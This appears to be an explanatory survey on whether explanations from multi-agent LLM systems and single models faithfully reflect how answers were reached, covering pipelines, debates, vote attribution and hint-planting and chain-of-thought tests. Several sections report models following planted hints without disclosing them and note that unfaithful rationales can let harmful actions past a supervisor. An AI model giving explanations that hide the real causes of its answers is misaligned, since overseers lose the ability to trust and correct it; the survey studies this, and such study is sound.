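# Faithfulness and quality of explanations from multi-agent LLM systems

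## What is a multi-agent LLM system, and what explanations does it produce?

A multi-agent LLM system is software that combines the work of two or more language-model agents on one task into a single result. A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues text by generating one token at a time. A token is typically a short word or part of a longer one. Providers usually charge by the token, so the cost of running a system is commonly stated in tokens.

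People use these systems to check factual claims, answer hard questions, review code and compile research reports. The system usually gives a written explanation with its answer, but several agents have produced text, often a lot of it, and it is not obvious which part explains the answer. Some of the text was written before the decision and may have influenced it, while the rest was written afterwards, perhaps by an agent that took no part in deciding.

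### Agents and their messages

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes agents as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". The model reads its instructions, then calls a tool such as web search and reads the result, repeating this until it writes an answer. *Beyond Individual Intelligence*, a survey of the field by Qi, Ma and colleagues (2026), also lists memory and planning as parts of an agent. The term also covers the simpler setup used in many experiments, in which a model has a role and a question but no tools.

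Agents in one system often run on the same model and differ only in their instructions. They are separated by context, the text a model processes when it generates the next token. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* includes separate contexts in its definition of a multi-agent system. An agent has access to other agents' work only to the extent that a person or some code has put that work into its context.

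A model often writes out intermediate steps, called its chain of thought, before answering. It may also attach a rationale, an explanation of its answer that the system can pass to other agents. In *What Do Agents Communicate?*, Chun and Ahmed (2026) studied what such messages contain by running five multi-agent designs on mathematics, question-answering and code problems, with three agents and three rounds each. They collected 41,330 exchanges, coded a sample of 400 by hand, and settled on five kinds of content: an answer, reasoning, verification of the reasoning, a reference to another agent's work, and a statement that the answer has not changed. They then used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to label the full set.

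In most combinations of design and task, about 90 percent or more of the messages contained reasoning. Verification was less common, appearing in roughly 30 to 44 percent of messages in debates with a judge and in fewer than 10 percent where agents simply read one another's answers and revised. These figures come from labels for the kind of text the agents wrote, so they don't measure whether the reasoning accurately described how each agent got its answer.

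### A pipeline of roles

In a pipeline, each agent does one job and passes the result on. Claim checking is a natural use, and *TRUST Agents* (Gaddam, Bulusu Venkata and colleagues, 2026) describes a typical design. Its sample claim, which might appear in a news article, is that a policy reduced unemployment and increased wages in 2024.

1. A claim extractor picks out the statements that someone could check and drops opinion and speculation.
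2. A retriever searches a store of documents, cut into passages of about 160 words, and ranks the passages by a mix of shared wording and similar meaning.
3. A verifier compares the claim with each passage. For each one it records a label (supports, contradicts, insufficient), a confidence score and a few reasoning points, then pools these into a verdict of true, false or uncertain.
4. An explainer agent takes the verifier's output and writes a report with a summary, numbered citations and a narrative of why the system chose that verdict.

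The user reads the text from step 4, but the system made the decision in step 3. Because the report cites passages, a reader can check whether its statements follow from the documents. If they do, the report has evidence support, which many papers confusingly call "faithfulness". A report can have evidence support and still misdescribe the decision. For example, every citation could be accurate even if the verifier's label depended on one passage about unemployment and the explainer built its narrative around three passages about wages.

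AgentFact, the fact-checking system in *RW-Post* (2026), divides the work in the same way. One agent reaches a verdict with a confidence score, and another then arranges the reasoning and evidence into a cited explanation. In *MERMAID* (2026), the checking agent instead alternates between a thought, an action such as a search, and an observation of the result, and gives the running record of these steps as its rationale. The agent writes this record before it reaches a verdict, so the record wasn't composed to fit the verdict. However, the thoughts in it are still generated text and may leave out whatever determined the answer.

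Some pipelines end with a reviewer. In *A Multi-Agent Approach for Claim Verification from Tabular Data Documents* (2026), a verifier agent reads another agent's explanation and provisional verdict, then approves them or returns them for revision. The explanation therefore comes before the final decision and can change it. The verifier checks for correctness and for consistency between the explanation and the verdict, but a well-made rationalization would also pass these checks. Much also depends on the reviewer's instructions. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) warns that a verifier with no criteria beyond "is this good?" will rubber-stamp what it gets. Microsoft offers a commercial version of this design, called Critique, in its Researcher tool, where GPT drafts a report and Claude reviews it before delivery.

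### A debate

In a debate, agents answer the same question, read one another's responses and may revise over several rounds. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) sets the procedure out formally. Each of *N* agents gives an initial answer. In every later round, each agent reads all the answers from the round before, its own included, and writes a new one. After *T* rounds the system returns the most common answer:

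$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{y} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[y_{i,T} = y]$$

Here $y_{i,T}$ is agent *i*'s answer in the last round, and the bracket is 1 when that answer equals *y* and 0 otherwise. With a single round, this is plain majority voting, and the agents never read one another's output. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025) studies a version in which the agents exchange reasoning as well as answers.

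The vote is an aggregator, the step that combines several outputs into one, and it counts only answers. Reasons may have led an agent to change its answer earlier, but the formula does not include them. A system that ends in a vote therefore produces no explanation of its own. To get one, a reader has to use an agent's rationale, read the whole transcript, or ask a model to write a summary afterwards.

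Weighted votes do not change this. Gaddam and colleagues also built an extended claim checker with a jury of four verifier personas, among them a "Strict Legalist" who prefers official sources and a "Causal Skeptic" who looks for faulty inferences about cause. Each persona returns a verdict, a confidence score and a brief explanation. The system gives persona *p* a trust score and adds up the votes for each verdict *v*:

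$$\text{trust}_p = 0.4\,\bar{s} + 0.4\,c_p + 0.2\,e_p, \qquad \text{Vote}(v) = \sum_{p:\,\hat{y}_p = v} \text{trust}_p \, c_p$$

The term $\bar{s}$ is the average retrieval score of the evidence, $c_p$ is the persona's confidence, and $e_p$ is 1 if the persona finished without an error. If the evidence scores 0.5, a persona that votes "true" with confidence 0.9 contributes about 0.68. Two personas that vote "false" with confidence 0.5 contribute 0.30 each, or 0.60 together, so the verdict is "true". Neither formula uses the brief explanations, so it would be wrong to report that this verdict was reached because the argument for it was better.

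The order in which an agent writes its output also matters, because a model generates text from start to finish and only earlier text can influence later text. In the debate prompts of *Minority Sentinel* (2026), an agent writes its reasoning, then its answer, then YES or NO for whether it has changed its position, and finally its reason for the change. That stated reason may well be true, but it cannot have caused the change, because the agent had already written its new answer.

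A system can let a judge agent decide instead of counting votes. The judge in *iMAD* (2025) reads the running transcript each round and fills in a form with its preference, then the side it supports, then a reason and an answer. It therefore gives its reason after choosing a side, unless it reasoned privately before filling in the form. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) uses a supervisor agent only when the debaters reach no majority. The supervisor reads the full debate history and explains its decision. For comparison, *Minority Sentinel* includes a judge that reads everything and outputs only the answer.

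### A lead agent that delegates

In the research tool that Anthropic describes, a lead agent reads the user's question, plans an approach and saves the plan. It then creates subagents, each with an objective, an output format and limits on its task, and they search the web in parallel. When their findings come back, the lead agent either requests more searches or writes a report. Finally, a CitationAgent goes through the report and the documents to find where citations belong.

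In this arrangement, the report is both the answer and, for most readers, the explanation. Its citations help readers check whether the evidence supports its claims. They do not establish that the lead agent drew a given sentence from the cited page, because the citations are added after the report is written.

The lead agent also receives little information about how its subagents reached their results. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, only a subagent's final message returns to the parent agent, which may summarize it again for the user. The searches and discarded results stay in the subagent's own transcript. This isolation is deliberate, since it keeps irrelevant material from filling the lead agent's context, but Anthropic also compares repeated handoffs to the "telephone game" because each one degrades the information. When a report omits the search that determined its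 conclusion, the most likely reason may be that the lead agent never received a record of that search.

Microsoft's Model Council is a variant that preserves more of the agents' output. It runs the same question through research agents built on GPT and Claude, keeps both full reports, and adds a summary. A reader who doubts the summary can check it against the reports.

Anthropic reported that its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. It graded the reports with an LLM judge, a language model that scores another model's text, on criteria including factual accuracy, citation accuracy and completeness. An LLM judge evaluates a system from outside, unlike the judge agent in a debate, which helps produce the answer. Anthropic's criteria cover evidence support and general quality, but not whether a report reflects how the agents worked.

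### Who reads these texts, and what can go wrong

| Text | Who writes it | When | For whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | Each agent | Before that agent's answer | The agent's own later steps; developers, if the system keeps it |
| Rationale | Each agent | With its answer, before the system decides | Other agents, a reviewer or a judge |
| Debate transcript | The debaters; software joins their messages | During the debate, before the vote or ruling | Debaters in later rounds, a judge, anyone who audits the case |
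| Judge's reason | The judge agent | With the ruling, sometimes after naming a side | The user, or debaters in the next round |
| Subagent's findings | A subagent | Before the final report | The lead agent |
| Final report | An explainer or lead agent | After the verdict in a pipeline; as the answer itself under a lead agent | The user |

Software can also log every message and tool call. A complete log reliably records who sent what to whom, but it does not show why a model produced its answer.

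Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Transparency in Agentic AI*, name five groups who want an account of what a system did: users, developers, auditors, regulators, and other people affected by its decisions. Most of them need the account to be faithful, meaning that it reflects the process that produced the answer. But as *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a model can produce a fluent rationale that does not reflect the computations behind its output.

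Developers want explanations for debugging. When users complained that Anthropic's research agents missed obvious information, its engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bad query, a poor source or a broken tool until they recorded full traces of the runs. A report that blamed the sources when the query was at fault would have led them to repair the wrong part. With several agents, there are more steps to trace. Qi and colleagues describe how one invented fact can pass through successive rounds and cause a failure far from the agent that introduced it.

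*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that explanations should foster informed trust, and it distinguishes an explanation's plausibility, meaning how convincing it is, from its faithfulness. An explanation that is convincing whether or not the process behind it was sound raises users' confidence in bad answers as well as good ones, without helping them tell the two apart.

To hold a multi-agent system accountable, someone must establish which agent made which decision and why. A person who appeals against a refused benefit claim will contest the stated reason. If the system actually refused for another reason, the person can win the argument and still get the same refusal next time.

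Of these uses, oversight is the most vulnerable to unfaithful explanations, because it relies on the text to reveal problems the reader does not yet suspect. A supervisor who reads agents' messages to stop harmful actions will let one through if the messages give an ordinary justification for it and omit the real reason.

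## What does it mean for an explanation to be faithful, and to whose reasoning?

The standard definition of faithfulness comes from research on single models. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) define it as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They reviewed how researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) evaluated explanations and found that many did not separate faithfulness from plausibility. To show why the difference matters, they describe a judge who consults a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation that comes with it. They argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case in that setting.

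The definition assumes one model with one process behind its answer. A multi-agent system has a process for each agent and an aggregator, so anyone who calls its explanation faithful has to say which of these it is faithful to. But most of the difficulties already arise with one model, where they are easier to see.

### Properties that are easy to mistake for faithfulness

Suppose a bank's model refuses a loan and explains that the applicant has only eight months of credit history, when the bank requires two years. But suppose the model refuses everyone from this applicant's postcode and approves everyone else, whatever their credit history.

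The explanation is plausible. It is also correct, since the applicant has eight months of history and the bank's own rule calls for a refusal. It has evidence support, because the application file records the eight months. It is consistent, because the model gives the same decision and reason on ten runs, and the reason fits the decision. But the explanation is unfaithful, because the credit history had no effect on the decision. The model would still refuse if the applicant had five years of history, but it would approve if the applicant moved to another postcode.

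All of these checks miss the problem because they compare the explanation with a reader's expectations, the facts, the file or the model's other outputs, not with the process that produced the refusal.

An explanation can also be faithful without being plausible. *From Plausible to Actionable* points out that a model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that faithfully reflects how it went wrong. A developer looking for the fault would want that explanation. This is why Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human ratings or human-written reference explanations to measure faithfulness. People cannot see the model's process (if they could, they wouldn't need the explanation), so their ratings measure plausibility. Reference explanations have a similar flaw, since they favour explanations of what the model should have done.

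They also warn against inferring faithfulness from how well people perform with an explanation. A system could highlight random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show what the model relied on.

Consistency is the closest of these properties to faithfulness, and it provides a limited test of it. Many evaluations assume that a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. On that assumption, two very different explanations for near-identical cases count against the method that produced them. Jacovi and Goldberg note that this test is better at disproving faithfulness than at proving it, because one bad pair is enough to disprove it but proving it would require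 checking an enormous number of pairs. The result also depends on which pairs are checked. An auditor who compared only applicants from the same postcode would find nothing wrong with the bank's explanations. The fault appears when the auditor finds an applicant from another postcode who was approved with the same eight months of history. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports a real failure of this kind, in which a model explained its choice in a dilemma about a car and pedestrians, then contradicted that explanation in its next choice when the researchers swapped the pedestrians' genders.

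Few explanations would pass every such test. An explanation approximates the process and leaves things out, so some input will always expose a gap between the two. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, and to establish for which models, tasks and kinds of input an explanation is faithful enough to use.

### One definition, many measures

Researchers cannot directly compare a written explanation with a model's reasoning process, so they work out what would follow if the explanation were faithful and check whether it does. Different researchers have chosen different consequences to check, which is why one definition of faithfulness has many measures.

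Two of the best-known measures come from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven datasets in which people had marked the passages that support each answer. An explanation here is a set of words *r* that a method picks out from the input text *x*. If $m(x)_j$ is the probability that the model gives to its predicted class *j*, then

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = m(x)_j - m(x \setminus r)_j, \qquad \text{sufficiency} = m(x)_j - m(r)_j$$

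where $x \setminus r$ is the text with the highlighted words deleted. Comprehensiveness is the confidence the model loses when it no longer has those words, so a high score is good. Sufficiency is the confidence it loses when it has nothing else, so a low score is good. If a classifier is 90 percent sure that a film review is positive, 40 percent sure without the highlighted words and 85 percent sure with only those words, comprehensiveness is 0.50 and sufficiency is 0.05.

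DeYoung and colleagues also measured agreement with the human highlights, and on film reviews the two kinds of score ranked two methods in opposite orders. One method chose words by attention (weights that the model computes internally). The other, LIME, alters the text many times and records how the predictions change. Attention matched the human highlights better (0.417 against 0.280), but LIME had the higher comprehensiveness (0.187 against 0.129). Choosing a method by its resemblance to human explanations would therefore have favored attention, even though its words had less effect on the model's predictions.

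Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can also disagree with each other. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) construct a small case with four input features and a model score of 20 when all four are present. Removing the features one at a time lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They score three explanations, each of which assigns an importance value to every feature, on comprehensiveness, sufficiency and infidelity. Infidelity is the average squared error from using the importance values to predict those four drops.

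| Importance values | Top two features | Infidelity (low is better) | Sufficiency (low is better) | Comprehensiveness (high is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each explanation scores best on one measure. The top row's explanation predicts all four drops perfectly but comes last on the other two measures, because the features interact. Feature 1 matters a lot when the others are present, but features 1 and 2 by themselves give a score of only 1 out of 20.

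Shanklin and colleagues trace such conflicts to three choices built into every measure: which comparisons to run (such as deleting the highlighted words or keeping only those), how to assess the model's response to each comparison (such as by the size of the drop or the error in a predicted drop), and how to combine the assessments into one number (usually as an average, but sometimes as a correlation). They rewrote eight existing measures in this form and concluded that all of them test whether a claim about the model's behaviour is accurate, but differ over what the claim is. Highlighting a phrase, for example, does not specify whether the claim is that the model needed those words or that those words were enough.

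What counts as a faithful explanation has to depend on how the explanation will be used. In the United States, a lender that refuses credit must give its principal reasons, and the official interpretation of the rule requires them to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure, developed by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, that picks these reasons by dividing the applicant's excess risk score among the factors. Suppose that a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit add 4 points of risk, but only when they occur together, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 points into 2 and 2, so a notice with room for two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet the applicant could remove 4 points by fixing either of the omitted factors. The notice is therefore a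 poor guide for someone who wants to know what to correct, even though the procedure's arithmetic is a defensible way to divide responsibility.

A good score can also be an artefact of the test. Deleting words leaves text unlike what the model normally reads, and Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, exploited this by training a detector to tell whole reviews from the fragments that the tests produce. Whole reviews still went to the original classifier, but when the detector recognised a review with its highlights deleted, the program returned a confidence of about zero. On film reviews with attention highlights, comprehensiveness rose from 0.18 to 0.89, although the classifier's predictions and highlights for whole reviews had not changed. Even random highlights scored 0.65 under this scheme, more than any real method scored without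 it.

Language models make these tests harder to interpret. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) extended sufficiency and comprehensiveness from highlighted words to explanations in sentences, but the tests still depend on altering the input and checking whether the output changes. According to *From Plausible to Actionable*, LLMs can change their answer over a missing comma, or give different answers to an identical prompt, so a changed answer may have nothing to do with the deleted reason. They can also keep the same answer after the relevant words are deleted, because they draw on what they learned in training. An unchanged answer does count against an explanation that attributes the answer to the deleted words. To interpret a changed answer, a tester has to repeat each run and measure how often the answer changes when nothing important in the input has.

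### Three levels of faithfulness in a multi-agent system

In a second paper, *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call the requirement of faithfulness "vague and incomplete" and restate it in terms of causes. They define an explanation method as faithful if it accurately describes causal information about how the decision came about. A chain of causes can run through several components, so the definition also applies to systems of agents, where it applies at three levels.

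At the lowest level, a single agent's rationale is faithful when the reasons in it produced that agent's answer. Researchers test this with the same methods they use for any single model, such as planting a hint in the question or cutting the chain of thought short.

The next level is the effect of one agent's message on another. Suppose agent B switches its answer to "false" after reading a message from agent A that contains an answer, an argument and a statement of confidence. B may have responded to the bare answer, to the confidence, or to A's role as an expert, though someone reading the transcript will probably assume that the argument persuaded it. A researcher can test this by sending B the same message with the argument removed or replaced by an irrelevant one. If B still switches, the argument did not cause the switch. A's rationale may still be faithful to A's own reasoning, since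 A can have relied on the argument even if B followed only A's confidence.

At the highest level, that of the whole system, a final report is faithful when it describes what produced the system's answer, including the aggregator. In the trust-weighted jury that Gaddam and colleagues built, one confident persona can outvote two hesitant ones. A report that gave only the winning persona's argument would omit the reason it won. *TRiSM for Agentic AI* (2025), a review of trust and security in these systems, similarly holds that explaining a result requires tracing which agent did what and how the agents' interaction led to the outcome. Explanation methods for single models do not address this directly.

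Joining faithful rationales from every component does not guarantee a faithful explanation of the whole system. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with a common two-part design for text classifiers. A selector reads the whole text and highlights some words, and then a predictor, which receives only those words, makes the decision. Many researchers accept the highlight as faithful because the predictor saw nothing else. DeYoung and colleagues treated such systems as inherently faithful and did not run their two faithfulness measures on them.

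The counterexample is an invented film review: "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." Suppose the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, but also to imitate human highlights, and people avoid giving "Iran" as a reason. It therefore highlights "disappointed", and the predictor returns "negative". The highlight accurately shows what the predictor received. But changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would make the prediction positive, so the selector had effectively made the decision before the predictor ran.

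That case is fictional, but Jacovi and Goldberg found signs that something like it can happen in trained systems. They trained another model to guess a system's decision from only the positions the selector had highlighted in the text, without the words themselves. On film reviews, this model scored 69 for one of the systems, where chance is 50. The positions therefore carried information about the decision, although the experiment does not establish that the system's predictor used it.

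A multi-agent pipeline has the same structure whenever one agent chooses what the next will read. If a retriever passes on only the passages that count against a claim, the verifier can give a fully faithful explanation of why those passages led it to answer "false". But the verifier cannot include the retriever's selection in that explanation, even though the selection determined the verdict.

### A vote of two to one

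An example makes the three levels easier to distinguish. Three agents check a claim about an event. Agents A and B vote "false" because the date in the claim does not match the one in the source document. Agent C votes "true". The majority rule returns "false", and a writer agent reports, "False, because the source is unreliable."

A reader who has the transcript will notice that the report and the rationales disagree. This is a reason for suspicion, but comparing the texts cannot show which is faithful, because A's and B's rationales may themselves be unfaithful. Perhaps both agents distrusted the source and mentioned the date because it made a tidier argument, in which case the writer has reported the real cause. To find out, someone has to change the inputs and run the agents again. We assume for now that A and B did rely on the date.

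| Change | Verdict if the report is faithful | Actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Make the dates agree, keep the unreliable source | "False" | "True", 3–0 |
| Keep the date mismatch, substitute a reliable source | "True" | "False", 2–1 |
| Remove the writer agent | "False" | "False", 2–1 |

The top two rows show that the report gives the wrong reason for the verdict. They apply the two measures from *ERASER* to a reason instead of a set of words. Changing the dates so that they agree, while leaving the source alone, shows that the stated reason isn't sufficient for the verdict. Substituting a reliable source shows that the verdict didn't depend on that reason either. If A and B had actually been reacting to the source, both results would have been reversed, and their rationales would have been at fault. If each change alone had been enough to turn the verdict to "true", the report would have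 been incomplete, because it would have named only one of the two things the verdict needed.

Removing the writer does not change the decision, because the writer runs after the vote. This shows that the report did not cause the decision, but it does not show that the report is a rationalization. The report may still describe the causes correctly, just as a court reporter can accurately describe a verdict without influencing it.

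The researcher can also test where the writer got its reason. Suppose she leaves the vote alone but edits the rationales before the writer sees them, so that A and B appear to object to a name instead of a date. If the report now mentions the name, the writer does use the rationales, and it probably misread the originals or summarised them badly. If the report still gives the source as the reason, the writer is composing its own justification. It has to do so if it receives only the verdict, because its context then contains nothing about the date. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) deliberately put models in this position, with prompts that stated a fixed decision and asked only for a justification. A model can answer such a prompt fluently, but it has no information about how anyone reached the decision.

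A faithful report would have been short: "False, by two votes to one. Both agents in the majority found that the dates do not match." A report that left out the vote, "False, because the dates do not match", would be less complete but would still pass both input tests. This is one reason to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree.

### A unanimous vote

Now suppose that C also notices the mismatch, so all three agents vote "false". Removing the agents one at a time then fails to show which of them was responsible. Without A, the vote is 2–0 and the verdict is still "false", and the same is true without B or without C. By this test, no agent made a difference, although their votes produced the verdict.

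Shanklin and colleagues describe the same problem in credit scoring. If a penalty applies when either of two factors is bad, and both are bad, fixing only one leaves the penalty in place. A test that changes one factor at a time therefore shows no effect from either.

The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, gives a different answer. Imagine that the agents join the system one at a time, in random order, and that credit goes to whichever agent's arrival changes the outcome. An agent's share is the average of what it earns over all the possible orders. Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, give the formula for a set *N* of agents as

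$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(|N|-|C|-1)!}{|N|!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

where $v(C)$ is the value that the group *C* achieves without the others. In the voting example, let $v(C)$ be 1 if the group has the two "false" votes needed for a majority of three, and 0 if it does not. Agent A then makes a difference only when it joins a group of exactly one. There are two such groups, B alone and C alone, and each has a weight of 1/6, so A's share is 2/6, or one third. B and C get the same. The shares add up to the whole result, and identical agents receive identical credit.

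For the same three votes, removing one agent at a time gives each agent zero credit, while the Shapley value gives each a third. Both results are correct because the methods measure different things. Removal compares the full system only with the system missing that agent, while the Shapley value averages the agent's contribution over every possible group. A report that credited the verdict to A's careful attention to dates would be wrong under either method, since both give all three agents equal credit.

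Neither number measures the agents' reasons. The shares would still be a third each if A had objected to the date, B to a name and C to the source. To test the reason, a researcher has to change the input again. If all three agents relied on the mismatch between the dates, making the dates agree will cause all three to switch, and the verdict will become "true". In that case the verdict depended on the date, even though it did not depend on any particular agent. That is more useful to a user who wants to know why the system rejected the claim, and removing agents would not reveal it.

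With real agents, even "remove A" is ambiguous, because later agents may have read what A wrote. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes replaying the original run up to the missing agent's first turn. After that, the remaining agents write new messages with fixed random seeds, and a baseline output, such as doing nothing, replaces the missing agent's contribution. These settings are choices of comparison in Shanklin and colleagues' sense, and a different baseline could produce different shares. Jiang and colleagues add that reruns are expensive and unstable, since removing an agent can change everything that follows.

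Jiang and colleagues instead compute the shares from a single run. An LLM reads the transcript and marks which statements each agent introduced, passed on or derived from earlier ones, and the method then works out which sets of agents were enough to support the final answer. In a medical question-answering system with three agents, this took 85.7 percent fewer model calls than testing every subset, and its rankings of the agents correlated well with those from the full test (0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement). In more complicated systems, they found cases where an agent's share of the content did not match the damage done by disrupting that agent. One would expect this from a method that reads texts, because if B repeats A's point, a transcript gives little indication of whether B took the point from A or would have made it anyway. They ran counterfactual checks on their LLM's judgments,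 and they acknowledge that there is no single correct account of who relied on whom.

### Is a traceable hierarchy an explanation?

Several designers of multi-agent systems argue that the structure makes decisions interpretable, because a person can follow the rationales from one agent to the next. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *PAMAS* for a system that detects fake accounts, misleading reviews and false news. Sixteen agents called Auditors each examine a limited set of features, such as the spread of an account's ratings or the tone of its reviews. Three layers of Coordinators above them combine their votes, and a Decision-Maker at the top has access to everything. Wang and colleagues write that "strict traceability" lets a person identify at once which agent contributed to a judgment and why.

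The "which" half of this claim is partly true. A Coordinator only adds up its subordinates' votes, using a stored trust weight for each, so it isn't really a reasoning agent. The system logs the votes and weights, so anyone can redo the sum. Because this step consists only of arithmetic, the log is a complete and faithful explanation of it.

The "why" half is weaker, partly because the Coordinators produce no reasoning. Each one instead inherits the explanation of its most trusted Auditor among those that agree with the result. Suppose one Auditor with a weight of 0.8 votes "benign", and three others with weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2 vote "malicious". The Coordinator returns "malicious", by 0.9 to 0.8, and passes up the reason given by the Auditor with 0.4, perhaps that the reviews are repetitive. The other two may have objected to the ratings and to the posting times, and without any one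 of the three votes the result would have been "benign". The inherited reason could be perfectly faithful to the Auditor that wrote it and still account for less than half of the weight behind the decision.

In the steps that do involve a language model, Auditors and the Decision-Maker give their decision before their reason, so the reason cannot have influenced the decision. The debate prompts of *Minority Sentinel* have the same weakness.

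In one case study, the Coordinators overwhelmingly voted "benign" on an account labelled User7430, citing high ratings, positive sentiment and reviews of consistent length. The Decision-Maker overrode them and returned "malicious", citing an abnormal frequency of interactions and a suspicious review. The account was benign. Anyone tracing this decision down through the hierarchy would find layers of reasons for the opposite verdict. Only the Decision-Maker's own paragraph explains the override, and nothing in the layers below can confirm that the interaction frequency was decisive.

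Wang and colleagues tested their system for accuracy and token cost, and it did well on both. On the fake-account data it reached 97.2 percent accuracy, against 94.5 percent for the best competing multi-agent design. They did not test whether its explanations were faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg had warned about claims of this type six years earlier, advising researchers to test claims of "inherent interpretability" the same way they test explanations written afterwards. Their example was attention, which many people took to be an explanation by design until experiments cast doubt on it.

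*Towards Responsible and Explainable AI Agents with Consensus-Driven Reasoning* (2025) describes a system that resembles PAMAS in this respect. It sends the same prompt to several models, keeps all their outputs, and presents the visible agreement and disagreement as a form of explainability. Disagreement among the models is a useful sign that the answer is uncertain, but it does not explain why any of them answered as it did.

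These arguments merge two properties that *From Features to Actions* (2026) lists separately in its criteria for explaining agentic systems. They are auditability, meaning support for debugging, replay and oversight, and faithfulness to the system's actual behaviour. A hierarchy of logged rationales provides a good deal of auditability. It also makes faithfulness easier to test, because the log shows where to intervene. For User7430, a tester could replace both the interaction frequency and the suspicious review with ordinary ones, leave everything else unchanged, and run the Decision-Maker several times. If it still returned "malicious" every time, its verdict did not depend on the two reasons it gave for overruling the Coordinators.

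## How is the faithfulness of a single model's explanation tested?

Researchers first developed faithfulness tests for a single model and its chain of thought, and tests of multi-agent systems largely adapt them. In nearly all of these tests, a tester changes the question, the written reasoning or the model itself, then checks whether the effect on the answer matches what the explanation implies.

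*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model finding the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 and 12 cm. In its chain of thought, the model writes that the squares of these sides add up to 169, so the third side is 13 cm and the perimeter is 5 + 12 + 13 = 30 cm. By the paper's definition, this chain of thought is faithful only if its steps affect the answer and it discloses every critical cause of the answer. Most tests check only one of these requirements.

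### Planting a hint

The tester asks a question and records the answer, then asks it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer but its chain of thought doesn't mention the hint, the tester counts the chain as unfaithful. In the triangle problem, the hint could be a false line in the prompt, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". A model that answers 32 and never mentions the line has left out the reason for its answer. The advantage of this test is that the tester planted the hint and so knows one real cause of the answer.

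Turpin and colleagues established the method in 2023 with a less obvious hint. They rearranged the options in a multiple-choice prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position. According to Barez and colleagues, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked that position even when it was wrong, which lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percent, and their explanations never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues tested reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent. Chua and Evans, also in 2025, found rates of 59 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 7 percent for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks that training. The two DeepSeek-R1 figures differ by 20 points, so the rate probably depends on the hints as well as the model.

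Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, ran the test on ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, using 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. They added a sentence such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B." When the hint was wrong, the models still chose the hinted option 74 to 85 percent of the time, and their accuracy fell by 65 to 74 points. Claude mentioned the hint in 51 percent of these cases, while the other two almost never did. Mentioning the hint more often did not make Claude more resistant, since it followed 80 percent of the wrong hints.

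They also tried a version of the position test, but position had almost no influence on the models, which chose the favoured position only 1 or 2 percent of the time when it was wrong. So although none of the explanations mentioned position, this is not evidence for or against their faithfulness.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues call this the "vanishing signal problem". They report that Claude Opus 4 began to reliably ignore planted cues and that Anthropic retired the test for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The medical results suggest the problem depends on the cue, because Claude 4.1 Opus ignored the position pattern but still followed the explicit hint. A model that stops following hints has become more robust, but its explanations may be no more faithful than before.

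### Cutting short or corrupting the chain of thought

Lanham and colleagues (2023) introduced tests that alter the model's written reasoning instead of the question. A tester can cut the reasoning short and ask for an answer, delete a step, insert a mistake, or replace the whole text with dots. If the model still gives the same answer, it did not need the original text. Barez and colleagues cite an example in which a model still answered that the square root of 144 is 12 after testers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from its reasoning.

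An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because, as in the unanimous vote, something else may have been enough to produce it. In the triangle problem, if a tester deletes only the line giving the third side, the 169 is still there and the model can take its square root again. A changed answer is ambiguous too. The model rarely encounters damaged chains, just as it rarely encounters reviews with words deleted, so the unusual text itself may have caused the change.

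Afolabi and colleagues used a variant of step deletion on the same medical questions. Each step of the model's reasoning had to quote the words of the question it relied on. The researchers then replaced those words in the question with "[REDACTED]" and ran the model again, letting it write new reasoning each time. This tested whether the facts cited in the model's reasoning affected its answer. Only about 10 percent of the redactions changed the answer.

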